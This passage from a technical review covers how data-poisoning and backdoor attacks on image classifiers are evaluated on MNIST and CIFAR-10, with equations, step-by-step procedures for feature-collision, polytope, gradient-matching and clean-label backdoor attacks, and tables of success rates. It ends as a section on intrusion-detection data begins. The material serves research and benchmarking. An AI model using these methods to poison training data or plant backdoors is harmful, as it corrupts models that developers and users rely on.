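| Label flipping | 1.52 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Back-gradient attack | 2.53 (27 hours) | 0.37 (239 hours) | 0.09 (2,153 hours) |
| Attack by Lu and colleagues | 2.79 (1.1 hours) | 1.50 (15 hours) | 1.11 (75 hours) |

The back-gradient attack took about 90 days of computing to make the convolutional network misclassify nine more test images out of 10,000.

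One could conclude that convolutional networks on MNIST are nearly immune. Lu, Kamath and Yu weakened that conclusion a year later in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023). The attacker first chooses bad parameters *w* for the victim and then looks for poison whose pull on them cancels the pull of the clean data:

$$g_{\text{clean}}(w) + \varepsilon\, g_{\text{poison}}(w) \approx 0$$

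Here *g* is the average gradient of the training loss. When the sum is zero, training that reaches *w* stays there. For logistic regression, they proved that an attacker can't reach some parameters if the share of poison is below a certain threshold, however extreme the poison records are. This attack did more damage than the one from 2022 on every dataset and model they tried. Suya and colleagues quote a 9.6-point increase in error for a convolutional network on MNIST with 3% poison. The measured increase at that share thus rose from 0.09 to 1.11 to 9.6 points as the attacks improved, so a small increase on MNIST may only mean that the attack was weak.

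### Why some datasets resist poisoning

Suya and colleagues asked whether the data can also explain weak results. They ran four of the strongest known attacks on linear models, each with 3% poison and no defence. The four did similar damage on any one dataset, but the damage differed greatly between datasets. The table gives the best attack's result on a linear support vector machine. It covers three pairs of digits, as well as Adult (census records), Dogfish (photographs of dogs and fish) and Enron (legitimate and spam emails).

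| Dataset | Error before poisoning | Increase, in points | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6–9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4–9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The paper's text puts the Dogfish increase at about 9 points, which is closer to the final error of 8.7%.

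Suya and colleagues explain the differences by how far apart the classes lie, how widely each class spreads, and how large the permitted region is. A small example with a single feature shows how each matters. Suppose there are 500 honest records in each of two classes, drawn from normal distributions centred on −2 and +2 with a standard deviation of 1. The victim puts the boundary halfway between the two class averages, at 0, and misclassifies 2.3% of fresh records.

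An attacker with a 3% budget adds 30 records at the right-hand edge of the permitted region, *u*, and labels them as members of the left-hand class. That class's average becomes

$$\frac{500 \times (-2) + 30u}{530}$$

and the boundary moves to the right by half the change.

| Class centres | Standard deviation | Permitted region | New boundary | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
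| −2 and 2 | 1 | −5 to 5 | 0.20 | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| −2 and 2 | 1 | −20 to 20 | 0.62 | 2.3% | 4.4% |
| −2 and 2 | 0.5 | −20 to 20 | 0.62 | 0.003% | 0.15% |
| −4 and 4 | 1 | −20 to 20 | 0.68 | 0.003% | 0.02% |

A larger region lets the attacker push the boundary further. When the classes are compact or far apart, the same push moves the boundary past few clean records.

For support vector machines, Suya and colleagues proved a related result on data of this kind, with the weight restricted to +1 or −1. The best attack puts all its poison at the two ends of the permitted region, with the wrong labels. If the region is large enough, the weight with the lowest training loss has the wrong sign. In the example with centres at −2 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1, this reversal would raise the error from 2.3% to 97.7%. By their condition, 3% poison can reverse the sign only if the region extends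 to about 96 on each side.

Real images have many features, but a linear model reduces each image to a single score, *w* · *x*. Suya and colleagues measured separation as the distance between the two classes' average scores, spread as the standard deviation of scores within the classes, and the size of the region as the gap between the highest and lowest scores that a permitted record can have. The last two columns of the results table show the resulting ratios. Both ratios are high for the digit pairs 1–7 and 6–9 and very low for Enron.

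An experiment that changed only the region, with the same clean data and budget, gives the explanation some support. Poison pixels on the pair 1–7 could range from 0 to *c* instead of 0 to 1, and the increase in error grew from 2.4 points to 4.9 at *c* = 3 and 15.6 at *c* = 10. Another test replaced images far from the boundary with copies of images close to it, and the increase rose to as much as 8.1 points.

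Suya and colleagues describe their findings only as correlations. The ratios in the table leave out test records that the clean model misclassifies. When those records are included, Adult's ratio of separation to spread falls from 9.65 to 1.45, close to Enron's, even though poisoning hardly affected Adult. They also calculated an approximate upper limit on the error that any attack could cause. For the 1–7 pair, the limit was 20.1%, while the best attack reached 3.6%. The pair has resisted the attacks known in 2023, but a much more effective one may still exist.

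### Label flips and backdoors on digits and clothes

An easy way to check whether a result depends on the digits is to repeat the experiment on different images in the same format. Khan and Abusager repeated theirs on Fashion-MNIST, which has the same image size and number of classes as MNIST but shows items of clothing. They again used 8,000 training and 2,000 test images. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost when they flipped 20% of the labels at random.

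| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 7.05 | 5.00 |
| Linear support vector machine | 4.95 | 6.00 |
| Random forest | 0.75 | 0.20 |

The random forest held up best on both datasets. Logistic regression was the most sensitive of the three models on the digits, but the other linear model was the most sensitive on the second dataset. The forest's stability applies only to random flips.

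The backdoor also worked on Fashion-MNIST, with a success rate between 96.67% and 100%. The largest loss of clean accuracy was 3.30 points, for the support vector machine at a 20% budget. Khan and Abusager did not report how often the models chose class 0 for the same images without the square. But clean accuracy on MNIST never fell below 82.85%, so the models can't have done this for more than about 19% of the MNIST images, and the square must account for most of the backdoor's success there.

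MNIST makes this backdoor particularly easy because the digits sit in the middle of the frame and the bottom-right corner is almost always black. A model can give the corner pixels a large weight without affecting its results on ordinary digits. For the two linear models, every pixel was also rescaled by its standard deviation before training. If no clean image has ink in the corner and 5% of the training images carry the square, each white pixel in the square is 4.4 standard deviations above its average. A trigger in the middle of the frame, where digits have ink, would be a harder test.

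### Common errors

The most common problem is a tiny training set, which exaggerates the damage an attack does and hides how slow the attack would be on the full dataset. If an attack is too slow to run on all 60,000 images, running it at several smaller sizes at least shows how damage and running time change with size.

Invalid poison can also distort results. Suya and colleagues found that some earlier evaluations had used poison points outside the range of real data. When they allowed wider pixel ranges on the pair 1–7, a weak attack became a strong one. The remedy is to set any pixel below 0 to 0 and any pixel above 1 to 1 after every step of the attack. Because image files store whole grey levels from 0 to 255, the experimenter should also round the finished poison to those levels before training the victim.

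An attacker who uses the test images to design the poison may get results that hold only for those images. Using separate validation images avoids this problem. Suya and colleagues let the attacker use the test images and saw the effect on Dogfish, which has only 1,800 training and 600 test images. At 3% poison, the error reached 31.8% on the test images but 6.5% on the clean training images.

Baselines and numbers quoted from other papers also need checking. Lu and colleagues describe their label-flipping rule as replacing each label *y* with 10 − *y*. Taken literally, this leaves every 5 unchanged and turns 0 into 10, which is not one of the classes. Suya and colleagues credit the same paper with a 22.9-point increase in error for logistic regression on MNIST, but the table in Lu and colleagues' paper shows 2.79.

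Finally, many differences on MNIST are small enough to be chance. Yadav and Bottou calculate that an error of 1% measured on 10,000 test images is uncertain by about 0.2 points either way. Comparing two models on the same images is more precise. Let *a* be the number of images that only the poisoned model gets wrong and *b* the number that only the clean model gets wrong. The poisoned model is worse, with 95% confidence, if

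$$a - b \ge 1.7\sqrt{a+b}$$

In Khan and Abusager's experiment, the forest's net loss of 15 MNIST images at a 20% budget passes this test only if there were at most 77 images that one model classified correctly and the other didn't. That number can't be worked out from their accuracy figures, so it helps to publish the prediction for every test image. The test also doesn't account for variation between training runs, which can only be measured by repeating them.

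### How far to trust results on MNIST

MNIST's main strength is that it allows careful experiments with little computing power. Suya and colleagues could run most of their attacks on a laptop. Their linear models gave almost identical results whatever the random seed, so chance in training explained little of the difference between attacks. With such models, researchers can also compare an attack with a calculated ceiling, such as the 20.1% for 1–7. MNIST is therefore useful for checking that an attack's code works and for studying how damage changes with the budget or training set size.

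The main argument against MNIST is that its digits are too easy to classify. Hardt and Recht note in *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) that this view is common in current research. Easy data can make a model look safer from poisoning than it would be on other data. The attack by Lu and colleagues lowered a convolutional network's accuracy by 1.11 points on MNIST but 4.29 on CIFAR-10. The gap between MNIST and the Enron spam data is far larger, and real attackers have a motive to target spam filters. Pixels also have a fixed range, whereas a network connection can carry almost any number of bytes, which may give an attacker a much wider range of permitted poison points.

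MNIST can also make a defence look better than it is, because 3% poison does little damage to a linear model trained on 1s and 7s, even with no defence. The digits 4 and 9 make a better test, since the same amount of poison does almost three times as much damage to a model trained on them.

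## Testing targeted and backdoor attacks on object images: CIFAR-10

Most of the MNIST attacks above try to raise a model's error on all digits. On CIFAR-10, researchers more often study targeted and backdoor attacks on deep networks, in which the attacker slightly alters a few hundred photographs.

### Where the photographs come from

CIFAR-10 is a labelled sample of Tiny Images, a collection of about 80 million pictures. *Do we train on test data?* (Barz and Denzler, 2019) describes how the makers of Tiny Images queried image search engines for some 75,000 concepts and shrank every result to 32 by 32 pixels. Each picture came with the search term that had found it, which was not always right, so Krizhevsky's team paid students to reject the pictures that did not fit their class. The students accepted partly hidden objects and unusual viewpoints, but rejected line drawings and pictures with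 several prominent objects. The team then checked every label and removed images that were nearly identical pixel by pixel.

According to Krizhevsky and colleagues, the test set has 1,000 randomly selected images of each class, and no image belongs to two classes. Pickup trucks, for example, count as neither automobiles nor trucks. CIFAR-10's images came from Tiny Images, which was retracted over sensitive content, according to the UC Irvine ML Repository's *CIFAR-10* page, so researchers can no longer easily draw new test images from it.

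CIFAR-10's classes don't overlap, but images from different classes often look alike. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that networks trained on unpoisoned data classified only 82.66% of cats and 85.73% of dogs correctly. Simple models do much worse, so experimenters use deep networks. A common choice is ResNet-18, an 18-layer network that classifies about 95% of the test images correctly with standard training.

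Photographs also have colour and texture, which leave room for changes too small to notice. Researchers usually set a perturbation limit ε, the most by which the attacker may change any single colour value:

$$\max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon$$

Colour values run from 0 to 255, and a common limit on the change to each value, ε, is 8 levels, or about 3% of the range. An image has 3,072 values, so small changes add up when they all move the model's output in the same direction. If a model computes a score *w* · *x*, they can shift it by as much as ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Deep networks are more complicated, but small changes can accumulate in them too. Human inspection offers little protection. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poison images that had altered pixels and correct labels.

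### Wrong labels and near-duplicates

For *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used a program to flag 275 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images as possibly mislabelled, and showed each to five online workers. For 54 images, or 0.54% of the test set, fewer than three workers agreed with the official label. A majority chose the program's alternative label for only 18 of the 54, and most of the others were ambiguous. The true number of errors in CIFAR-10 may be higher, since nobody checked the images that the program had not flagged. The same procedure found 15 errors in the MNIST test set.

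These label errors hardly affect the measured success of a backdoor attack, which experimenters can test on thousands of images. They matter more in a targeted attack, where each trial depends on one image. If an experimenter draws 100 targets at random, the chance of including at least one of the 54 mislabelled images is about 42%. Suppose a target is labelled "cat" but shows a dog, and the attacker wants the model to classify it as "dog". A clean model may already do so, and the trial would then count as a success even though the poison had no effect.

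The remedy is to run each target through a clean model first. Xu and colleagues did this in one analysis of 9,000 combinations of a target and an attacker's class, and discarded 1,135 because the clean model already assigned the target to the attacker's class. That share is unusually high because they chose half of the targets from the images that are hardest for networks to classify.

Near-duplicates are more common. Barz and Denzler used a network's features to find the closest training image for each test image, and one annotator inspected the closest pairs. They found 286 test images with a duplicate in the training set and 39 with one in the test set, together 3.25% of the test set. None was an exact copy. Most pairs came from the same camera shot, with a different crop, scale or colour balance. Frogs and automobiles had the most duplicates and cats the fewest. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers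 Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) counts about 800 test images because it includes any pair showing the same object in the same pose.

Duplicates make clean accuracy look better than it is. A network with 110 layers misclassified 5.3% of the whole test set but none of the test images that have a duplicate in the training set. Barz and Denzler replaced all the duplicates with new photographs to make a test set called ciFAIR-10, and the average error of six networks rose by 0.41 percentage points.

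Near-duplicates should have the opposite effect on a targeted attack. If the training set contains nearly the same photograph as the target with its true label, the poison has to outweigh that example too. About 3% of random targets have such a copy by the lower count and 8% by the higher one, so these copies can change the average success rate by at most 3 or 8 percentage points. The effect could be larger if all the targets come from one class.

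### Three ways to train the victim

A deep classifier has a feature extractor *f*, which turns an image into a list of numbers (512 in ResNet-18), and a final linear layer, which turns these features into a score for each class. How much an attack can achieve depends on which of these parts the victim trains on poisoned data.

- Training from scratch produces a new feature extractor, so the attacker doesn't know in advance which features it will compute.
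- End-to-end fine-tuning starts with a trained network and adjusts all its parameters, usually by small amounts.
- With a frozen feature extractor, the victim trains only the final layer. An attacker who has a copy of the extractor can calculate the exact features of every poison image.

Developers often use the last two for transfer learning, in which a network trained on one dataset is put to work on another.

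### Targeted attacks on features

All the attacks below are clean-label attacks. The attacker alters base images, which are ordinary training photographs from the class that the attacker wants the victim model to choose by mistake.

*Feature collision* alters a base image *x*_b until its features are close to those of the target *x*_t. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, write the poison image as

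$$x_p = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x)-f(x_t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x-x_b\|^2$$

The first term draws the features towards the target, and the second keeps the picture similar to the base image. With a fixed perturbation limit, the attacker drops the second term and cuts any larger change back to the limit after each step.

A short calculation shows why this can work. Let *s*(*x*) = *v* · *f*(*x*) + *c* be the final layer's score for the attacker's class minus its score for some other class. Then

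$$s(x_t) \ge s(x_p) - \|v\|\,\|f(x_t)-f(x_p)\|$$

Training pushes *s*(*x*_p) up because the poison image carries the attacker's label. Once *s*(*x*_p) exceeds the last term, the target gets the attacker's label too. The argument holds only if the distance between the two sets of features is small, which is hard to achieve if the attacker may change each pixel only slightly.

*Convex polytope* removes the need for any one poison image to match the target. It surrounds the target's features with those of *J* poison images:

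$$\min_{\{c_j\},\{x_j\}} \; \frac{\|f(x_t)-\sum_{j} c_j f(x_j)\|^2}{2\,\|f(x_t)\|^2} \quad \text{subject to} \quad c_j \ge 0,\;\; \sum_j c_j = 1,\;\; \max_i|x_{j,i}-x_{b_j,i}| \le \varepsilon$$

If the objective reaches zero, the target's features are a weighted average of the poison images' features. Since the final layer is linear, the target's score *s*(*x*_t) is the same weighted average of the poison images' scores. If those scores are all positive, the target's score is too. *Bullseye Polytope*, a later version, places the target near the middle of the group of poison images, so the target is more likely to stay inside the group if the features shift a little.

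### Gradient matching

Training from scratch changes the feature extractor, so the attacker can't rely on matching features. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, instead match the effect that images have on training. If the attacker could add the target to the training set with the wrong label, training would move the parameters θ so as to lower the loss on that false example. The attack alters *P* base images so that together they move the parameters in nearly the same direction. Write *g*_t for the gradient of the loss on the target with the attacker's label, and *g*_p for the sum of the poison images' gradients with their correct labels. The attacker minimises

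$$B = 1 - \frac{g_t \cdot g_p}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_p\|}$$

*B* is 0 when the two gradients point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. Its value doesn't depend on their lengths, which vary greatly in the course of training. The procedure is:

1. Train a clean model and keep its parameters fixed.
2. Choose *P* training images of the attacker's class and add small random changes.
3. Shift, crop or flip the altered images at random, as the victim's training program is likely to do.
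4. Calculate *B*, adjust the changes to reduce it, and cut them back to the perturbation limit.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times. Then start again from other random changes, and keep the set of poison images with the lowest *B*.

Let *g* be the full training gradient, including clean images, and *g*_t the gradient of the loss on the falsely labelled target. A small training step of size α changes the target loss by about −α *g* · *g*_t. The loss falls when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, and if this keeps happening the network learns the false label. But the attacker optimises the poison on one clean model, while the victim's parameters pass through many other values during training, so the match is not guaranteed to hold for all of them.

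The attack needs one trained model, plus about as much computation as one pass through the training data. MetaPoison, the first attack to succeed on networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, simulates several training steps at a time and needs the equivalent of almost 9,000 passes.

### Two clean-label backdoors

The *clean-label backdoor* first changes each base image so that a trained model finds it hard to classify:

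$$\hat{x} = x_b + \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(x_b+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)$$

The loss is high when the model can't recognise the object. The attacker then adds a small patch as the trigger. Because the object has become a poor predictor of the label, the victim model should rely more on the patch.

The *hidden-trigger backdoor* puts no patch in the training set. The attacker takes a photograph from the class that the victim should misclassify, adds the patch to get *x̃*, and makes a base image's features match those of the patched photograph:

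$$x_p = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x)-f(\tilde{x})\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x-x_b\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

This attack is feature collision with a patched image as the target. The patch first appears after training, when the attacker uses it.

### What happened when the set-up changed

Schwarzschild and colleagues wanted to know how far published success rates depended on each paper's choices. They first recreated the original experiments as closely as they could. For each of 100 trials, they drew a trained model, a target, an attacker's class and the base images at random. Each backdoor trial also succeeded or failed on one image, so the backdoor rates aren't the same measure as a success rate over all triggered test images.

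| Attack | Poison images | Perturbation limit | Victim | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 50 of 50,000 | Penalty only | Variant of AlexNet, an older design; end-to-end fine-tuning | 92% |
| Convex polytope | 5 of 500 | 25.5 | ResNet-18, final layer only | 88% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 500 of 50,000 | 16 | Narrow ResNet from scratch | 86% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 800 of 50,000 | 16 | Variant of AlexNet, final layer only | 69% |

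All three victim models had already trained on clean CIFAR-10 images before they were fine-tuned on poisoned ones from the same dataset, unlike in ordinary transfer learning. The penalty in feature collision also allowed large distortions, and one of the resulting cat images was unrecognisable.

They then changed the set-ups, and the next table gives the success rates in percent. A dash means that they did not run that test or that the change was already part of the baseline.

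| Change | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 92 | 88 | 86 | 69 |
| Normalisation and augmentation, Adam optimiser | 42 | 37 | – | – |
| Normalisation and augmentation, SGD optimiser | 51 | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| ResNet-18 as victim | 4 | – | 80 | 18 |
| Perturbation limit of 8 | 7 | 80 | 10 | 59 |
| Extractor trained on CIFAR-100 | 16 | 100 | 2 | 25 |
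| Architecture unknown to the attacker | 4 | 16 | – | 2 |
| Target flipped left to right | 7 | 40 | – | – |

Data augmentation randomly flips and crops the training images, so the victim model rarely trains on the exact pixels that the attacker prepared. It is standard practice because it improves accuracy. The AlexNet variant used for feature collision classified 74% of test images correctly without normalisation or augmentation, and 86% when trained with both and with SGD. The baseline attacks therefore succeeded against models that few developers would want to use.

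SGD and Adam are methods for updating a network's parameters. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that models trained with SGD are significantly harder to poison, but their results support this only for the convex polytope attack, whose success rate fell from 37% to 12% when SGD replaced Adam. The main text gives the lower figure as 19.09%. Feature collision succeeded slightly more often with SGD, but chance could explain the difference. These runs also changed normalisation and augmentation together, so they don't isolate the effect of either.

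The flipped target is a simple stand-in for a real object photographed from another angle. Feature collision succeeded in only 7% of these trials.

Both backdoor attacks succeeded more often with larger patches. The hidden-trigger attack succeeded in 20% of trials with a patch of 3 by 3 pixels, 33% with 5 by 5 and 69% with 8 by 8, which covers 6% of the image. The clean-label backdoor's success rate rose from 86% to 97% and 100% over the same sizes. It also depended on the patch's pattern, falling to 2% with the hidden-trigger attack's patch shrunk to 3 by 3 pixels.

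### The size of the training set

Schwarzschild and colleagues also varied the size of the training set, keeping the budget at 1% and the rest of each attack's set-up unchanged.

| | 5 of 500 | 25 of 2,500 | 100 of 10,000 | 300 of 30,000 | 500 of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 46% | 67% | 72% | 72% | 78% |
| Convex polytope | 100% | 98% | 82% | 55% | 26% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 6% | 2% | 4% | 30% | 92% |
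| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 26% | 43% | 55% | 59% | 53% |

Convex polytope succeeds far more often than feature collision at 500 images and far less often at 50,000, so a comparison at only one size would give a clear result that doesn't hold at the other. The baseline for convex polytope also used 5 poison images among 500 and succeeded in 88% of trials, so a difference of a dozen points in this table should be read with caution, but the reversal is much larger than that.

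These runs changed both the number of poison images and the size of the training set, so they don't show whether the count or the share matters more. Other results from the same paper kept the count fixed as the training set grew. With a frozen extractor trained on CIFAR-100, 100 feature-collision images succeeded in 59% of trials when the training set had 2,500 images, and in 23% when it had 10,000. With 250 poison images, the rate was 93% among 2,500 and 14% among 25,000. Adding clean data weakened this attack, unlike the language model backdoor of Souly and colleagues, which needed about the same number of poisoned documents at every size. One reason may be that the 250 poison images made up the attacker's entire class in the smallest set, while the larger set also included clean images of that class.

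### The common benchmark

Schwarzschild and colleagues published a benchmark with fixed rules so that attacks can be compared on equal terms. The perturbation limit is 8 levels. A random seed fixes the targets and base images, so every attack is tested on the same 100 cases. The attacker has a ResNet-18, and backdoor attacks may use any 5-by-5-pixel patch. All victim models train with SGD, normalisation and augmentation.

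In the transfer test, the victim has a frozen feature extractor trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 other classes, and trains a final layer on the first 250 CIFAR-10 images of each class. The attacker may alter 25 of these 2,500 images. The victim uses the attacker's own extractor in the white-box version and two other architectures, VGG11 and MobileNetV2, in the black-box version. In the test from scratch, the attacker may alter 500 of the 50,000 training images, and the result is an average over all three architectures. Both budgets are 1% of the training set and 10% of the attacker's class.

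| Attack | Transfer, white-box | Transfer, black-box | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.33% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.67% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.33% |
| Witches' Brew (gradient matching) | – | – | 26% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5% | 6.5% | 1% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10% | 9.5% | 2.67% |

Many of these figures are close to what a clean model would produce by mistake. A network with 95% test accuracy assigns a random target to a particular wrong class about 0.6% of the time. In the white-box transfer test, the clean ResNet-18 is only 80% accurate, so this rate is about 2%. When networks were trained from scratch, feature collision succeeded in 4 of 300 runs, which is hardly evidence that it worked.

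The appendix gives lower transfer results for four of the attacks: 16% for feature collision, 24% for convex polytope, 3% for the clean-label backdoor and 2% for the hidden-trigger backdoor in the white-box test. The higher figures match another table in the same appendix, so they may be correct. The difference matters most for the hidden-trigger backdoor, which beats chance at 10% but not at 2%.

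The budget is generous by one measure. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten class names and counted how many of the first 100 results came from each source. The largest source supplied between 5 images (for "frog") and 14 (for "dog"). An attacker who controlled one website could therefore sometimes supply 10% of a class's images, but usually could not.

### Why the ranking changes

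Feature collision, both polytope attacks and the hidden-trigger backdoor depend on where images lie in feature space. When the victim uses the attacker's frozen extractor, training can't move the poison images' features. A victim that trains from scratch develops a different extractor, for which the poison images are probably just slightly noisy photographs of their own class. This explains why Bullseye Polytope's success rate drops from 85% to 2.33%. A frozen extractor with a different architecture causes almost as large a drop, to 8.5%.

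Gradient matching takes all the network's layers into account and doesn't need fixed features, so it keeps more of its effect when training starts from new random weights. It still works best on the architecture for which the attacker made the poison. It succeeded in 45% of trials on ResNet-18, 25% on MobileNetV2 and 8% on VGG11, and the benchmark's 26% is the average of the three.

Augmentation probably explains part of Bullseye Polytope's lead over convex polytope in the white-box test. Cropping and flipping the poison images shifts their features slightly, even when the feature extractor is frozen. A target in the middle of the poisons' features can stay inside the group after such a shift, while one near the edge may fall outside.

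The number of poison images can also change which attack works better. In the white-box transfer test, convex polytope succeeded more often than feature collision with 25 poison images (33% to 22%), but less often with 250 (49% to 93%). Making the poison on several architectures at once also helped against unseen architectures, raising feature collision's black-box success rate from 17% to 69% with 250 images.

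The benchmark's rules put the clean-label backdoor at a particular disadvantage. Schwarzschild and colleagues apply the perturbation limit to the patched image, so the patch in the training images can differ from the photograph by only 8 levels. The attacker later adds the patch to the target at full strength, so the victim has to learn a bright pattern from faint copies. Even in the original set-up, lowering the limit from 16 to 8 cut this attack's success from 86% to 10%.

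The benchmark also has a version for TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of slightly larger photographs. Against models trained from scratch on TinyImageNet, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 44% of trials and gradient matching in 32%. Each attack had only 25 trials, so the difference could easily be chance, but Bullseye Polytope clearly did much better than it had against models trained from scratch on CIFAR-10.

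### Results from 2025 and 2026

Two recent papers report new runs of the benchmark's attacks. Xu and colleagues tested gradient matching on 100 images of planes, aiming to have each image classified as each of the nine other classes, with eight networks for each combination of image and class. Han and colleagues ran 20 trials of each attack before testing a defence. The table also includes their results for newer backdoors, which follow different rules. All these results are for ResNet-18 victims without a defence.

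| Attack | Training | Benchmark (2021) | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | From scratch | 45% | 78.94% (Xu and colleagues), 75% (Han and colleagues) |
| Bullseye Polytope | Transfer, white-box | 85% | 100% (Han and colleagues) |
| Feature collision | Transfer, white-box | 22% | 15% (Han and colleagues) |
| Narcissus | From scratch | – | 91.2% (Han and colleagues) |
| Wicked Oddities, three versions | From scratch | – | 89.7% to 93.8% (Han and colleagues) |

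Gradient matching now looks considerably stronger than it did in 2021. Differences in the targets, the attack's settings (such as the number of restarts) and the length of training may each account for part of the rise. Xu and colleagues trained for 40 epochs (passes through the training data), compared with 200 in the benchmark. In tests by Han and colleagues, the success rate rose with the perturbation limit, from 75% at a limit of 8 to 95% at 16 and 100% at 22.

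The transfer results are harder to compare. Han and colleagues used 500 poison images, and their clean victim models reached almost 95% accuracy, compared with 80% in the benchmark. Their victim models evidently had much better features or more training data, so the rise from 85% to 100% doesn't show that Bullseye Polytope has improved.

The newer backdoors have much higher success rates. *Narcissus* searches for a faint pattern that drives images strongly towards the attacker's class, and the attacker needs only examples of that class and an unrelated public dataset. *Wicked Oddities* keeps an ordinary trigger and selects which images to poison, since some contribute more to the attack than others. Both altered 500 images, all from the attacker's class, and Han and colleagues measured their 90% success rate on the 9,000 test images of other classes. The victim models kept a clean accuracy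 of about 95%. These attacks used their own trigger designs rather than the benchmark's 5-by-5 patch under a limit of 8, so their success rate can't be compared directly with the clean-label backdoor's 1%.

*Checkerboard* (2026) introduces another clean-label trigger, which the attacker can calculate from a formula without any training data. Its CIFAR-10 tests also differ from the benchmark's, because the attacker's class is always class 0 (airplanes) and the results are averages over five runs. It does give the budget as a share of both the training set and the attacker's class.

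The strongest targeted attacks in both recent papers date from 2020. Gradient matching works best when the victim trains from scratch, and Bullseye Polytope works best when the victim uses a known frozen extractor. Among the clean-label backdoor attacks that Han and colleagues tested, success rates of around 90% are now common with 1% of the training set poisoned.

### Easy and hard targets

An average success rate hides large differences between targets. In the tests on planes by Xu and colleagues, 58.67% of the combinations of target and attacker's class succeeded in all eight networks, while 17.44% succeeded in fewer than 40% of them. To predict which targets are hard, they trained *M* = 100 clean networks for *N* = 40 epochs each and recorded how often the networks classified each test image correctly along the way:

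$$\text{EPA} = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{f_{m,n}(x_t)=y_t\}$$

An image has an ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA) of 1 if every network classifies it correctly from the first epoch. Gradient matching succeeded in 47.28% of attempts on the 50 planes with the highest scores and in 93.83% on the 50 with the lowest. For one car with a score of 0.0275, 98.61% of the attacks succeeded. Clean networks almost never classified that image as a car, so an attack on it needed little effort. One would also expect to find mislabelled images among those with low scores.

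The gap between hard and easy targets can nearly disappear when the poisoning budget is large. For dogs, an easy class to attack, a 1% budget gave success rates of 96.3% on hard targets and 98.8% on easy ones, while a 0.1% budget (50 images) gave 26.3% and 66.2%. In a separate test on ten hard images, however, raising the budget from 1% to 5% increased success only from 63.8% to 72.5%.

The same pattern appeared with a frozen extractor, even though Xu and colleagues used only targets that all the clean models ended up classifying correctly. Bullseye Polytope succeeded on 49.8% of the hard targets and 94.7% of the easy ones, while feature collision succeeded on 1.2% and 28.4%. They recommend that researchers report success on the hardest targets instead of a random sample. However, the score is specific to the dataset, and on TinyImageNet it didn't reliably predict which targets were hard.

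### A recommended set-up

Transfer tests run quickly and make a good first check. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, one feature-collision or Bullseye Polytope attack took about a minute on a single graphics card, while training from scratch took up to 1 hour and 40 minutes. At that speed, 100 trials from scratch would occupy one card for about a week. The choices below keep the experiment close to the benchmark and correct for its main weaknesses.

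| Choice | Reason |
|---|---|
| Use the official split and compare the download with the checksum that Krizhevsky and colleagues publish. | Other researchers can then work with identical files. |
| Exclude test images with known label errors or training duplicates from the list of targets. Report clean accuracy on ciFAIR-10 as well as on the official test set. | A wrong label can create a false success, and a duplicate can protect a target and raise clean accuracy. |
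| Train ResNet-18 from scratch with SGD, normalisation and augmentation. Add a frozen extractor trained on CIFAR-100 as a second test. | Realistic training weakens several attacks, and an attack that leads in one of these settings may fail in the other. |
| Test the same poison on VGG11 and MobileNetV2, and report each network separately. | An average of 26% can stand for anything from 8% to 45%. |
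| Limit changes to 8 levels per colour value, and state whether the limit covers the patch. | Looser limits allow visible distortions, and a faint patch makes a backdoor much harder to plant. |
| Start with 500 poison images, 10% of one class, and repeat with 250 and 50. | At 1% of the training set, easy and hard targets can look the same. |
| Keep a fixed budget of 500 images and repeat the test with a smaller training set. | This separates the effect of the count from that of the share. |
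| Draw 100 targets and attacker's classes with a published random seed, and add a group of targets with high EPA. | Fixed class pairs and easy targets can flatter an attack. |
| Run every target through clean models first, and discard those that already get the attacker's answer. | The remaining successes are more likely to come from the poison. |
| For a backdoor, use several attacker's classes, and measure all test images from the other classes with and without the trigger. | One class may be unusually easy, and the test without the trigger serves as the control. |

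## Testing attacks on network intrusion detectors: NSL-KDD

A network intrusion detection system monitors traffic and raises an alarm when a connection looks like an attack. Many such systems use a classifier trained on earlier connections, and operators retrain it as traffic changes. Anyone who can send traffic to the network may therefore be able to place records in the next training set. Researchers often test this threat on NSL-KDD, although its connections come from a simulation run in 1998.

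### From a simulated air base to NSL-KDD

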